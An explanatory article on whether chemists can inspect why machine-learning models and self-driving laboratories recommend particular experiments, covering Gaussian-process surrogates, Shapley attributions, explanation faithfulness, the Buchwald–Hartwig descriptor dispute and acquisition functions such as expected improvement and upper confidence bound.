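# Can scientists inspect why an AI model proposed a chemical experiment?

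## How a model comes to propose an experiment, and three meanings of "why"

Before running a reaction or making a material, a chemist chooses the starting substances, catalyst, solvent, amounts, temperature and time. There are usually far more combinations than a laboratory could test, so chemists have traditionally narrowed them down using experience, published precedent and rules of thumb. Machine-learning models now do part of this work, using the results of earlier experiments or a large collection of published reactions to recommend a specific experiment to run next. Sometimes a chemist carries it out by hand. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next experiment.

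A chemist who receives a recommendation may reasonably ask why the model picked that combination. The quality of the answer depends on the type of model and on what the chemist means by "why", which can refer to at least three different questions.

The reason for an experiment was easier to find in some early systems. Adam, which King and colleagues built to study yeast genetics, stored competing hypotheses as statements in logic and chose experiments that would separate them. In principle, scientists could look up the reason for one of Adam's experiments, which was the pair of hypotheses it could tell apart. Adam's successor Eve, a robotic system from 2015 for early-stage drug discovery, emphasized efficient search instead. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces today's self-driving laboratories back to Eve, not Adam.

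### One turn of the loop

*Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and fairly simple example. The laboratory, named Ada, was a robot arm surrounded by instruments. Its task was to improve thin films of spiro-OMeTAD, an organic compound that carries positive charge in some solar cells. How well it carries charge depends heavily on additives and heat treatment. The two things the software could vary were the ratio of a cobalt salt (the dopant) to spiro-OMeTAD and the number of seconds the film spent in a stream of hot air.

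For each sample, the robot mixed a solution, spun it onto a glass slide, heated it, photographed it, and measured its optical spectra and electrical conductance. A program turned the spectra and conductance into one number, "pseudomobility", a quick stand-in for the property the researchers cared about, which was how easily positive charge moves through the film. They used a stand-in because measuring that property directly usually requires building a multilayer device. ChemOS, the software that coordinated the laboratory, took this number and used an algorithm called Phoenics to design the next experiment. Each film took about twenty minutes. MacLeod and colleagues ran two independent campaigns of 35 samples, each in under 30 hours, and both converged on about 0.4 equivalents of dopant and 75 seconds of heating.

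Phoenics is a form of Bayesian optimisation. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) calls this the most widely used way of finding the next experiment. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes the standard version as a cycle. The software first fits a surrogate model to some initial results. This statistical model predicts the outcomes of untried experiments and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The software then scores each candidate with an acquisition function, a formula that combines predicted value and uncertainty. The robot runs the highest-scoring candidate, and the software refits the surrogate with the new result included.

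The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It does not fit a single curve to the data. It assigns probabilities to all the curves that remain compatible with them, so that for any untried conditions x it returns two numbers, a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). What connects an untried experiment to past ones is the kernel, a formula for how strongly two results should resemble each other given how far apart their conditions lie. For a single variable a common kernel is

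k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²),

where s² sets how much the results vary overall and l, the length scale, sets how far one can move in temperature, say, before an old result stops counting as evidence. The software normally estimates both from the data. Near past experiments σ is small. Far from all of them σ is large, and the prediction slides back to a baseline that is often just a constant chosen before the campaign began.

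Researchers can inspect all of this arithmetic. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation campaigns. For every suggestion, the software stores the acquisition function, its value, and the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty. In that narrow sense, researchers can see exactly how a current self-driving laboratory arrived at a recommendation. But, as Wakabayashi and Otsuka stress, the arithmetic concerns only the number that the researchers chose to optimise, which for Ada was pseudomobility.

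### Recommenders without a loop

A chemist planning a new synthesis often has no data from earlier runs of the reaction to fit a surrogate to, so researchers train neural networks on large collections of recorded reactions. Given the starting materials and the desired product, the network ranks catalysts, solvents and reagents. *Global* models try to cover organic chemistry broadly, while *local* models serve a single reaction family and suit finer adjustment, according to *Machine learning-guided strategies for reaction conditions design and optimization*.

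*A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* describes an early global model, from Jensen and co-workers, that predicts reaction conditions in the order a chemist might choose them: the catalyst, then the solvent given that catalyst, then the reagents, then the temperature. For reactions that were not in its training data, its top three suggestions included the recorded conditions half the time. The synthesis-planning suite *ASKCOS* (2025) similarly makes separate predictions for the added substances, the temperature range and the relative amounts.

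These networks are counted as accurate when their predictions match the conditions on record. They predict the conditions chemists have used most often, without regard to yield, so a model may propose a solvent simply because many people have used it. *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions* (Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained on electronic notebooks at the drug company AstraZeneca. They reached a top-three accuracy of about 90 per cent but needed periodic retraining, because the conditions chemists use change over time. *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (Beker, Roszak and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained on more than 10,000 carefully selected literature examples of one coupling reaction offered no meaningful prediction of the best conditions, even when only the solvent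 and the base were in question. *Predictive chemistry*, a review from the same year, is more cautious, concluding that noise and bias in literature data can, in some cases, keep a model from outperforming a guess based on popularity.

Agreement with the recorded conditions is uneven. *HiRes* (2026), a recommender that also retrieves similar past reactions, ranks the recorded catalyst first in 93 per cent of cases and the recorded solvent first in 53 per cent.

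Language models are the third kind of recommender. They write proposals in ordinary prose, often with a supporting argument. An early example, Coscientist, used GPT-4 with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and run chemical experiments. In their review of this work, Möller and colleagues attribute the strength of such systems to the chemical knowledge that the models acquire in training, and consider them weak on chemistry that the literature covers thinly. They also cite a test in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the measured results in an optimisation task. The language-model agents performed about as well as before. They evidently relied on prior knowledge and made little use of the incoming data, even though the accompanying text may have suggested otherwise.

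In practice, laboratories combine these methods. In *La Agente Óptima*, the language model interprets the goal, writes the campaign program and intervenes when something breaks, while the optimiser makes the repetitive choices. A chemist who wants to know why such a system made a recommendation may have to examine both the surrogate, which scored the candidates, and the language model, which determined what the surrogate would search.

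### Three questions in one

In an invented but ordinary case, a chemist is running a Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common reaction in which a palladium catalyst joins two carbon fragments, one carrying a halogen such as bromine and the other boron. The mixture needs a base. The software has fitted a surrogate to the results of twenty earlier runs, the best of which gave a 72 per cent yield. It recommends potassium phosphate as the base, in a mixture of dioxane and water at 80 °C. The surrogate predicts a yield of 68 per cent for this combination, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

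The chemist might be asking why the model predicted 68 per cent, which is a question about *prediction*. Earlier runs with this base, or at nearby temperatures, gave certain yields, and the kernel carried them over to the proposed experiment. No chemistry need be involved. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* (Ismail, Landrum and Riniker, 2026) compared five ways of describing reactions to a model, using four public sets of small-scale parallel experiments. The descriptions ranged from quantum-chemical quantities to bare labels, which contain no chemical information and only distinguish one substance from another, so that potassium phosphate is simply base number three. Models trained on the labels had the highest errors but still performed "surprisingly well". The main comparison was lenient because the test reactions could share substances with the training reactions, but a surrogate partway through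 a campaign is in roughly the same position.

Or the chemist might be asking about *selection*, meaning why the software chose this experiment over a candidate with a different base and a predicted yield of 74 per cent. Suppose the rival is close to past runs, so the standard deviation of its prediction is only 2 points. Under a popular acquisition function, expected improvement (the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far), the rival scores about 2.2 points and the phosphate run about 4.2. The software picks the phosphate run despite its lower predicted yield because that yield is more uncertain and could beat the best result by more. An explanation of the choice therefore has to compare the two candidates, not just list the virtues of phosphate.

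The third meaning of "why" is the chemical *mechanism*, or what happens in the flask. The base helps the boron-bearing fragment pass its carbon group to the palladium, and the water helps dissolve the base. Nothing in the surrogate represents this mechanism, so the answers can conflict. If the earlier phosphate runs all happened to use a fresh bottle of catalyst, the model's prediction is based on the phosphate even though the catalyst caused the results.

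In a real example from Ada, the second campaign clustered its samples around a lesser peak, at very high dopant levels and more than 200 seconds of heating, before it found the best conditions. The prediction was based on the good scores of films already made under those conditions. The selection followed from the design of Phoenics, which alternates between exploiting good regions and exploring unknown ones, and which eventually left the peak. To understand why the peak existed at all, MacLeod and colleagues went back to the photographs. Films with intermediate amounts of dopant had broken up into droplets on heating, while heavily doped films had not. They hypothesised that the dopant, which melts at 189 °C, made the film more stable than spiro-OMeTAD alone, which softens at around 124 °C.

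Analysing the algorithm could not have produced that explanation. Phoenics received a dopant ratio, a heating time and a pseudomobility, but its calculation did not use the photographs. People proposed the mechanism as a hypothesis, based on evidence the optimiser did not have.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this gap is general. They write f for the true relationship in nature, h\* for the trained model that approximates it, and g\* for an explanation of that model. Scientists can check h\* against outcomes in the world and g\* against h\*. Neither check examines how f produces its outcomes, so even perfect results on both would not show that the model reaches its answers the way nature does. Oh and Jin accept that a model's reliability justifies some belief in its predictions, but deny that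 it justifies belief about mechanisms. They still allow an explanation to suggest a hypothesis, provided that theory or evidence from outside the model supports the hypothesis or an experiment can test it. This seems right for chemistry, and less discouraging than it sounds, because chemists can test hypotheses in the laboratory.

### What counts as an explanation

Methods that inspect a model can at best explain a prediction or the selection of an experiment, because explaining the mechanism requires outside evidence. For a *post hoc explanation*, a separate method computes the explanation after the fact, for instance by dividing a predicted yield among solvent, base and temperature. In a *readable model*, the explanation is part of the model itself, such as a short formula, a rule, or a past reaction that the model cites and actually uses.

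In either case, the explanation should be *faithful*, meaning that it names what actually determined the model's output. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the chemistry. In the example above, "The model favoured phosphate because the phosphate runs scored well" is faithful even if the fresh catalyst caused the high scores. An unfaithful explanation that makes chemical sense is harder to spot. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in distinguishing faithful explanations from *plausible* ones, which satisfy a human reader whether or not they describe the model. Chemists are at risk of accepting plausible but unfaithful explanations because their training equips them to find a good reason for almost any sensible set of conditions. Ismail and colleagues observe that chemists more readily trust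 models whose output fits chemical intuition, but intuition can test only whether an explanation is plausible.

Researchers disagree about whether post hoc methods can be good enough. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that these methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, so the model need not contain parts that a person could interpret. It also raises a deeper difficulty, the Rashomon problem, which is that several models may predict equally well while relying on different inputs. Even a faithful explanation of one of those models then depends partly on which model the researchers happened to train. This can easily happen in a campaign with twenty data points.

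### What chemists want the reasons for

Safety is the most pressing use. King warns that automated science can connect reasoning "directly to dangerous physical actions", and a chemist can't tell from a high predicted yield whether a mixture will boil over or give off a toxic gas. That is a question about mechanism, which the chemist has to answer from knowledge outside the surrogate.

To catch errors, scientists need to check both the prediction and the data behind it. Möller and colleagues describe a catalysis campaign with 25 variables and 160 experiments, in which a language model kept to a narrow group of formulations and made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. A team of experts with the same budget explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average. The experts also spent 34.7 person-hours thinking, against about one hour for the agent,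 so inspection reduces the time saving that makes automation attractive. Skipping inspection is risky too. Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* describes an autonomous laboratory whose operators claimed more than 40 new materials in 2023. Critics soon reported systematic errors in both the computation and the experiments.

Some researchers want to learn chemistry from the model as well as get a good recipe. Wakabayashi and Otsuka give an example from growing films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. After an autonomous campaign, the researchers fitted a second model to the accumulated data and found that the four growth settings acted almost independently, apart from an interaction between temperature and oxygen. This suggested tuning one setting at a time and then adjusting temperature and oxygen together. People tried this procedure by hand and improved the films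 further. This was an independent test of the sort that Oh and Jin ask for, although it confirmed a useful rule for growing films and not the physics behind the rule.

The remaining use is deciding what to do next, including whether to continue. One campaign with *La Agente Óptima* aimed to find a liquid that meets a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. The system reached 67.8°, concluded that the available reagents probably could not achieve the target, and recommended changing the formulation. Möller and colleagues judge that inference correct. Before ordering new reagents on that basis, a chemist would want to see how much of the mixture space was still uncertain when the search stopped.

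## Tracing a surrogate's prediction to its inputs and past data

The chemist asked three questions about the potassium phosphate run, and the one about prediction is the easiest to answer. If the surrogate is a Gaussian process, the software has already computed numbers that provide much of the answer. The model's length scales describe how the prediction varies with each input, and a set of weights links the prediction to individual past experiments. For other surrogates, and often for Gaussian processes too, researchers use a separate method to divide the prediction among its inputs. In a long argument over one palladium-catalysed reaction, researchers have tested how much chemists should believe the results.

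### What a Gaussian process shows directly

The kernel shown earlier had a single length scale. When a campaign varies several inputs, researchers usually give each its own:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σ_d (x_d − x′_d)² / 2l_d²)

The sum runs over the inputs, and l_d is the length scale of input d. If a past experiment and a new one differ only in temperature, by 20 °C, and the length scale for temperature is 10 °C, the exponential is about 0.14. The past result then has little influence on the prediction at the new temperature, and the predicted yield can change sharply between the two. If the length scale is 100 °C, the exponential is 0.98 and the past result carries over almost unchanged. When the length scale is much longer than the range tested, temperature has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

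Recent materials studies use a separate length scale for each input. *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization reveals HiPIMS deposition rates exceeding direct current sputtering* (2026) concerns a way of coating surfaces with short, intense pulses of plasma. Its Gaussian processes have separate length scales for the number, spacing, width and frequency of the pulses. *Boron Co-Alloying in AlScN Wurtzite Ferroelectrics* (2026) has one for boron content and one for scandium content. Both studies use a Matérn kernel, which allows a slightly rougher response than the formula above, but the length scales have the same meaning.

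Length scales are easy to misread. A length scale depends on the units of its input, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that "nearby" depends on how the variables are scaled, which is why researchers often normalise them first. It also reflects how quickly the trend in the result changes as an input varies, not how much the input matters. A steady 40-point rise in yield across the temperature range fits a long length scale, while a 5-point ripple needs a short one. A length scale also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether heating or cooling the flask would improve the result.

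The software usually estimates these scales by picking the values that make the observed results most probable, and this probability can have more than one peak. The boron study restarted its search from 20 random points to avoid settling on a lower peak, which is probably enough with 850 samples and two elements. The software normally reports only the highest peak, but in a campaign with twenty runs and five inputs, a second peak may be almost as high. One peak might have temperature mattering and the solvent ratio not, and the other the reverse.

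The link to past experiments is more concrete. If the length scales and the baseline m are fixed, the predicted value is a weighted sum of the results so far:

μ(x) = m + Σ_i w_i(x) (y_i − m), with w(x) = (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y_i is the result of past run i, k(x) lists the similarity of the proposed experiment to each past run, K holds the similarities of the past runs to one another, σ_n² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. A run tends to get a large weight if it resembles the proposal and a smaller one if other runs are similar to it. The software can therefore list the past runs used to calculate any prediction and how many points each contributed. For the phosphate run, a chemist could check that list against the laboratory notebook and find that the high-yielding runs all used the fresh bottle of catalyst.

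The list needs careful reading because a run's listed contribution can differ from the effect of adding that run to the data. In an invented example, the baseline yield is 50 per cent, the length scale is 20 °C and there is no noise. One run at 60 °C gave 40 per cent and another at 90 °C gave 70 per cent. For a proposal at 80 °C, the weights are 0.36 and 0.77, so the first run subtracts 3.6 points, the second adds 15.3, and the prediction is about 62. If a third run at 100 °C gave 60 per cent, the weights become 0.26, 1.33 and −0.60, and the prediction rises to about 68. The third run is listed as subtracting 6 points, although adding it raised the prediction by 6. The prediction rose because the runs at 90 °C and 100 °C together show the yield improving as the temperature falls, and the model extends that trend towards 80 °C.

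Removing each past run in turn and recording how much the prediction changes is therefore safer, and it takes almost no computation for a campaign of ordinary size. But if two runs are near-duplicates, removing either one changes little because the other is still there, so both look unimportant even when the prediction depends heavily on the pair.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Attribution methods try to estimate how much of a high predicted yield comes from the ligand (the molecule that binds to the metal catalyst and tunes it) and how much from the solvent, which a list of past runs does not show. The method that recurs in recent laboratory campaigns is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and colleagues popularised in 2017, according to the boron study. It is based on an older rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members, with the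 inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

For a model with n inputs, forming the set N, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs already revealed, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when input i is revealed next. The first bracket weights that change so that every order of revealing the inputs counts equally.

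In an invented example with two inputs, ligand and solvent, the average predicted yield over all the reactions is 40 per cent. It is 55 if only the ligand is known, 60 if only the solvent is known, and 80 if both are. The ligand adds 15 points if it is revealed first (from 40 to 55) and 20 if it is revealed second (from 60 to 80), so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. The solvent adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 22.5. The two values sum to 40 points, the difference between the average prediction of 40 per cent and the prediction of 80 per cent for this reaction.

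This guaranteed sum makes the method attractive, but it hides interactions between inputs, which chemists usually want to know about. Separately, the ligand and solvent would add 15 and 20 points, which together would bring the yield to 75. The remaining 5 points come only from combining this ligand with this solvent. The Shapley values assign 2.5 of those points to each, so the resulting values of 17.5 and 22.5 don't show that there was an interaction.

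Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and evaluating the model on every subset soon takes a lot of computation as inputs are added. In models made of decision trees, each tree is a series of yes-or-no splits, so an algorithm can follow the branches without trying every subset. This is partly why SHAP is so often used with tree models. These include the *random forest*, which averages many trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data, and *gradient boosting*, which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. SHAP can also divide a neural network's prediction among parts of its input, down to single atoms, or divide the value of the acquisition function instead of the prediction.

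The sputtering study used a Gaussian process to produce the trade-off curves between the objectives, but it calculated Shapley values from separate gradient-boosted models of the deposition rate, each with 500 trees. The reported percentages therefore describe the tree models and can't show whether the Gaussian process responds differently to pulse width. The study also gives each setting a single plus or minus sign based on a rank correlation, which would misrepresent a setting whose effect rises and then falls. The boron study applied SHAP to its Gaussian process, so its explanation at least describes the surrogate itself.

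*Automation-Assisted Photoinduced Atom Transfer Radical Polymerization* used SHAP on a model that predicts whether a mixture will form a polymer. The ligand influenced the predictions most, followed by the metal and then the photocatalyst. The researchers found this unsurprising, since the complex of metal and ligand drives the reaction. The ranking is therefore plausible, in the sense used earlier, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness because it also depends on how widely the campaign varied each ingredient.

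*Partial dependence* is a simpler tool. The software sets the temperature to 60 °C in every past run, leaves the other inputs as they were, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this at 70 °C, 80 °C and so on. The result is a curve of average predicted yield against temperature. A SHAP dependence plot is similar, but it shows each run's Shapley value for an input against the value of that input. *Small-Data Machine Learning Uncovers Decoupled Control Mechanisms of Crystallinity and Surface Morphology* (2026) used SHAP dependence plots and a ranking by average absolute Shapley value in a three-round campaign to grow gallium oxide films.

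### The Buchwald–Hartwig dispute

In all of these cases, someone fits an accurate model, asks which inputs matter, and draws a chemical conclusion. The best-documented test of that procedure began with *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues, 2018), a study by Abigail Doyle's group at Princeton and researchers at the drug company Merck. The researchers studied the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, in which palladium joins a carbon ring to a nitrogen atom. Drug makers use this reaction widely, but it often works poorly when a molecule contains an isoxazole, a small ring with neighbouring nitrogen and oxygen atoms. They added isoxazoles to the flask as separate substances, rather than building them into the starting materials, and measured how much the isoxazoles interfered with the reaction.

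A robot ran every combination of 15 aryl halides (the carbon rings), 4 ligands, 3 bases and 23 additives, which came to 4,608 reactions including controls. Software computed 120 quantities, called descriptors, for each reaction, such as atomic charges and vibration frequencies. A random forest trained on 70 per cent of the reactions predicted the yields of the remaining 30 per cent with a typical error of 7.8 percentage points and an R² of 0.92. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average yield.) When the test reactions contained eight additives that were absent from the training data, R² was still 0.83.

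To find out which descriptors mattered, Ahneman and colleagues shuffled the values of one descriptor at a time, retrained the forest and measured how much worse its predictions became. Four of the five most important descriptors described the additive. One was the NMR shift of the additive's carbon 3, which is next to the nitrogen; the shift reflects the electrons around that carbon. Together, the four suggested that additives that readily accept electrons harm the reaction. The researchers hypothesised that palladium was attacking the additive's bond between nitrogen and oxygen instead of the aryl halide. They tested this in the lab with two isoxazole additives from the test set. The one with the lowest predicted shift did not react with a palladium compound at room temperature. The one with the highest formed a new species within an hour, and when it competed with an aryl bromide, palladium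 reacted with roughly equal amounts of each.

Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser, at the University of California, San Francisco, read an early online version of the Princeton group's paper. According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists*, Chuang found flaws in key graphs and tables within days, and the pair helped the group correct minor bugs. As a control, they then replaced each substance's chemical descriptors with random numbers, trained the same kind of forest, and got nearly the same predictions.

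Random barcodes work because the reactions form a grid. In a random split, every aryl halide, ligand, base and additive in the test reactions has already appeared many times in the training reactions, in other combinations. The forest only needs inputs that distinguish the substances, so that it can learn how each one usually performs. A random barcode does this as well as a charge or an NMR shift, and bare labels did equally well. Because a forest can reach this accuracy with no chemistry in its inputs, the accuracy is not evidence that the other forest used the chemical information in its descriptors. Keiser told UCSF that chemical features might well be involved, but that the study had "failed to prove it".

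In *Response to Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling"*, Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018) conceded that random splits cannot show whether a model generalises to new substances, and that their original test with new additives was a poor way to tell the models apart. Six of its eight additives had ordinary effects, so a model that predicted the average for every new additive would look good. But they objected to one of Chuang and Keiser's harsher tests, in which R² fell to 0.19, because the plate held out for that test contained all four of the severe "reaction poisons" and the forest had been trained on none of them.

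Their own tests moved poisons between the training and test data. The table gives R² on additives that the models had not seen.

| Test additives | Chemical descriptors | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Plate 2, after exchanging one poison for an ordinary additive | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Plate 1, after the same exchange | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Four sets spread evenly across the ranking by average yield | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.11 |
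| Fourteen variants of plate 2, each with one to three poisons | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 0.36 ± 0.20 |

Descriptors do better than labels in every row, but by a wide margin only where the test set contains many poisons. The last row, 0.63 against 0.36, also overstates the benefit of descriptors. Estrada and colleagues trained another model with no information about the additive, and it scored 0.54 ± 0.15 on the same fourteen sets. Labelling the additives made the predictions worse than ignoring them, which accounts for much of the gap. The gain from knowing the additive's chemistry is about 0.09.

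Another argument in the reply is weaker. Shuffling the yields reduced R² to about zero, which the researchers took as proof that the descriptor model encodes meaningful information. This result shows only that the data contain a pattern, because a model trained on barcodes would show the same drop. Their defence of the importance ranking was stronger. Chuang and Keiser had shown that random forests can be biased in favour of certain descriptors, so Estrada and colleagues repeated the analysis with a variant designed to avoid this. The carbon 3 shifts of the additive and the aryl halide both stayed in the top five. The researchers acknowledged that with only three or four bases and three or four ligands, it was hard to tell whether the forest was using the chemistry of these reagents or merely identifying them.

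Olexandr Isayev, an outside expert then at the University of North Carolina, told Chemistry World at the time that "the truth is probably somewhere in between". *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets* (Zahrt, Henle and Denmark, 2020) supported the general warning with data on a different reaction. Whether chemical descriptors beat random numbers depended on how the researchers divided the data, which covered 1,075 reactions from a grid of 43 catalysts and 25 pairs of starting materials. Under a random split, none of the three kinds of descriptor did significantly better than random numbers. When the researchers kept some catalysts and starting materials out of the training data, all three did significantly better. On reactions in which every component was new, the random-number models were useless, while the chemical ones still made reasonable predictions.

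The most informative test of the original study came from Doyle's own group. In *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021) left out one additive at a time, with all 180 of its reactions, and predicted those yields from the remaining data. Only the random forest beat both baselines, which were a forest with random descriptors and the average yield under the same conditions. It beat the forest with random descriptors by 2 to 6 per cent, which they considered too little to make the model more useful for prediction. Typical errors ranged from 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the additive. On a second data set, of 740 reactions that put fluorine into alcohols, no model was distinguishable from the plain average.

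They then looked for the source of the small advantage by replacing all the descriptors of one component at a time with noise. Only replacing the additive's descriptors made a significant difference. Random numbers worked just as well as the real descriptors for the aryl halides, ligands and bases, so there would have been little support for attributing a prediction to a particular charge or orbital energy of those components.

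Only the carbon 3 shift remained, and its interpretation changed. The partial dependence curve had a step at about 150 parts per million. Żurański and colleagues looked at the structures and found that most additives below the step had a hydrogen atom on carbon 3, while those above it had something else there. The poisons tended to have the hydrogen. This led to a revised mechanism, in which palladium first inserts into the nitrogen–oxygen bond and the additive then loses that hydrogen and rearranges into a different compound. They tested the compound that one of the poisons would form, and it severely inhibited the reaction. It is still unclear whether this compound, the palladium adduct or both are responsible for the poisoning.

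The attribution was useful because it directed chemists to one position on one component, and experiments found something there. But the same descriptor supported an explanation based on electron-poor additives in 2018 and one based on a removable hydrogen in 2021, and the forest could not have been used to decide between them. The data set is still a standard benchmark for yield prediction, though *log-RRIM* (2024) notes that it is narrow, with one reaction type, a single amine and only five products. A new model that reports high accuracy on it may therefore be less accurate on other reactions.

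### Correlated inputs and impossible experiments

In the 2021 analysis, replacing all the additive's descriptors with noise made the forest's predictions worse, but replacing them one at a time made little difference, and most of the individual effects were not significant. A molecule's descriptors all follow from its structure, so they tend to be correlated, and a forest retrained without one can recover much of the same information from the others. Each descriptor therefore looks dispensable on its own, like the near-duplicate runs described above.

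Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among correlated inputs, but the split depends on how the calculation defines "knowing only the ligand". Suppose that a reactor's pressure always rose with its temperature, and that a surrogate fitted to the reactor's data uses only the temperature. The average prediction is 50 per cent, and the prediction for a hot, high-pressure run is 70 per cent. There are two common ways to divide the 20-point difference between temperature and pressure.

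In one method, the software keeps the known input and fills in the others with values from all past runs, regardless of the known value. Revealing the pressure alone then changes nothing, so temperature gets 20 points and pressure gets none. This correctly describes the model, but the software has to run it at high pressure and low temperature, conditions the reactor never had and perhaps could not have. The model has no data there, so its predictions are arbitrary. In practice, most models use both inputs to some degree, so these arbitrary predictions enter the average.

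In the other version, the software fills in the missing inputs only from runs that resemble the known value, so every combination is realistic. But high pressure implies high temperature, so revealing the pressure alone moves the average to 70. Temperature and pressure get 10 points each, although the model ignores pressure. This version describes the data more than the model, so it isn't a faithful explanation by the definition used here. When inputs are correlated, a chart of Shapley values is hard to interpret if readers don't know which calculation produced it.

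With chemical descriptors, an impossible combination of values describes a molecule that does not exist. An example is an isoxazole with another isoxazole's carbon 3 shift but its own charges and orbital energies. Partial dependence makes such combinations at every point on its curve, including the curve with the step at 150 parts per million. Żurański and colleagues' reasoning was better supported once they turned from the curve to the structures of real additives.

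One remedy is to treat each substance as a single input and exchange whole molecules. In a complete grid, where every halide was tested with every ligand, each exchange gives a reaction that someone could run. But the chemist then learns only that the additive lowered the predicted yield, not which of its properties did so. The remedy also doesn't help with temperature and pressure, because the chemist wants to separate their effects.

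Bayesian optimisation also creates correlations, because later runs in a campaign share similar settings as the search narrows to good conditions. The gallium oxide campaign began with an even grid of temperatures and pressures, moved on to regions where the model was uncertain or wrong, and finished close to the predicted optimum. This narrowing also shifts the average from which the Shapley values start. If the average over the first round is 40 per cent, the Shapley values for a prediction of 80 per cent divide 40 points among the inputs. Once the data are full of good runs, the average might be 70 per cent, leaving only 10 points to divide for the same prediction. Researchers can avoid this shift by choosing a fixed set of background conditions, such as an even grid over the whole search space, and reporting it. However, the average then includes regions with few experiments, where a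 Gaussian process's predictions stay close to its baseline.

### Equally accurate models

Small data sets make all this worse because they increase the risk of the Rashomon problem, in which equally accurate models rely on different inputs. Suppose a laboratory has always used ligand A in solvent X, with yields near 40 per cent, and ligand B in solvent Y, with yields near 70. One model adds 30 points for ligand B, another adds 30 for solvent Y, and a third adds 15 for each. All three reproduce the data exactly. Their prediction of 70 for B in Y is 15 points above the average of 55. A faithful attribution assigns all 15 points to the ligand in the first model, all 15 to the solvent in the second, and 7.5 to each in the third.

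The Buchwald–Hartwig forests were a large-scale case of this. Under a random split, the forest using chemical descriptors and the forest using random barcodes were almost equally accurate. An NMR shift ranks as the most important input to the first forest, while the equivalent ranking for the second would list positions in a barcode.

Refitting the surrogate many times, on resampled data or from different starting points, shows how much an attribution varies. If the solvent's share ranges from 5 to 30 points across models of similar accuracy, the chemist knows not to rely on it. Agreement between refits is less informative than it appears, because models of the same kind tend to favour the same explanation among those that fit, and they all have the same gaps in their data. It helps to include different kinds of model, as the Princeton group did when it compared forests with linear regression,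 neural networks and others.

The model must first predict well on a fair test, since an attribution for a model that cannot predict explains very little. What counts as fair depends on how the model will be used. The sputtering study kept repeats of the same condition together when it divided its data, so that the model could not score well by memorising a duplicate. For claims about chemistry, Zahrt and colleagues recommend test reactions in which every component is new, several different divisions of the data, and control models that use random descriptors or bare labels. Chuang and Keiser proposed a wider set of such controls in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, which warns that learning algorithms readily exploit experimental artefacts. These controls can expose an unsupported claim. Passing them shows that the descriptors carry some chemical information, but not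 which descriptor is responsible for the model's performance. Testing on new components also requires data that a campaign doesn't have early on. With twenty runs and four solvents, leaving out one solvent may remove a quarter of the data.

Another experiment is often the better remedy. The three models of ligands and solvents predict yields of 70, 40 and 55 per cent for ligand B in solvent X, so a single run of that combination would rule out at least two of them. An optimiser set only to find a high yield may never select that run, so a chemist who wants the reason has to request and pay for the experiment.

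Shapley values can attribute a prediction only to inputs that somebody recorded. The surrogate for the phosphate runs had no input for the bottle of catalyst, so its Shapley values could not attribute any part of a prediction to the bottle. The plain list of past runs is more useful in such a case, because the chemist can use it to look up those runs in the notebook.

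## Explaining why this experiment was chosen over the others

The software picks experiments using an acquisition function, which is based on both the predicted yield and the uncertainty of that prediction. A chemist who has traced a predicted yield to its inputs and past runs therefore still doesn't know why the software picked that experiment. Even a faithful explanation of the prediction can make the choice look like a mistake if it leaves out the uncertainty.

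Suppose a campaign has come down to two candidates. The surrogate predicts a yield of 70 per cent for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 50 per cent for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 15. The software scores both with the *upper confidence bound*, one of the most common acquisition functions:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

The researchers choose κ, and a larger value favours less familiar conditions. If κ is 2, A scores 70 + 2 × 3 = 76 and B scores 50 + 2 × 15 = 80, so the software runs B even though A's predicted yield is 20 points higher. If the two predictions are independent, B has only about a one in ten chance of a higher yield than A, according to the surrogate.

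An attribution of B's predicted yield might show that the solvent raises it and the temperature lowers it. Nobody could infer from this that B would be chosen, because the same analysis of A would look much better. B was chosen because of its standard deviation, which the attribution leaves out.

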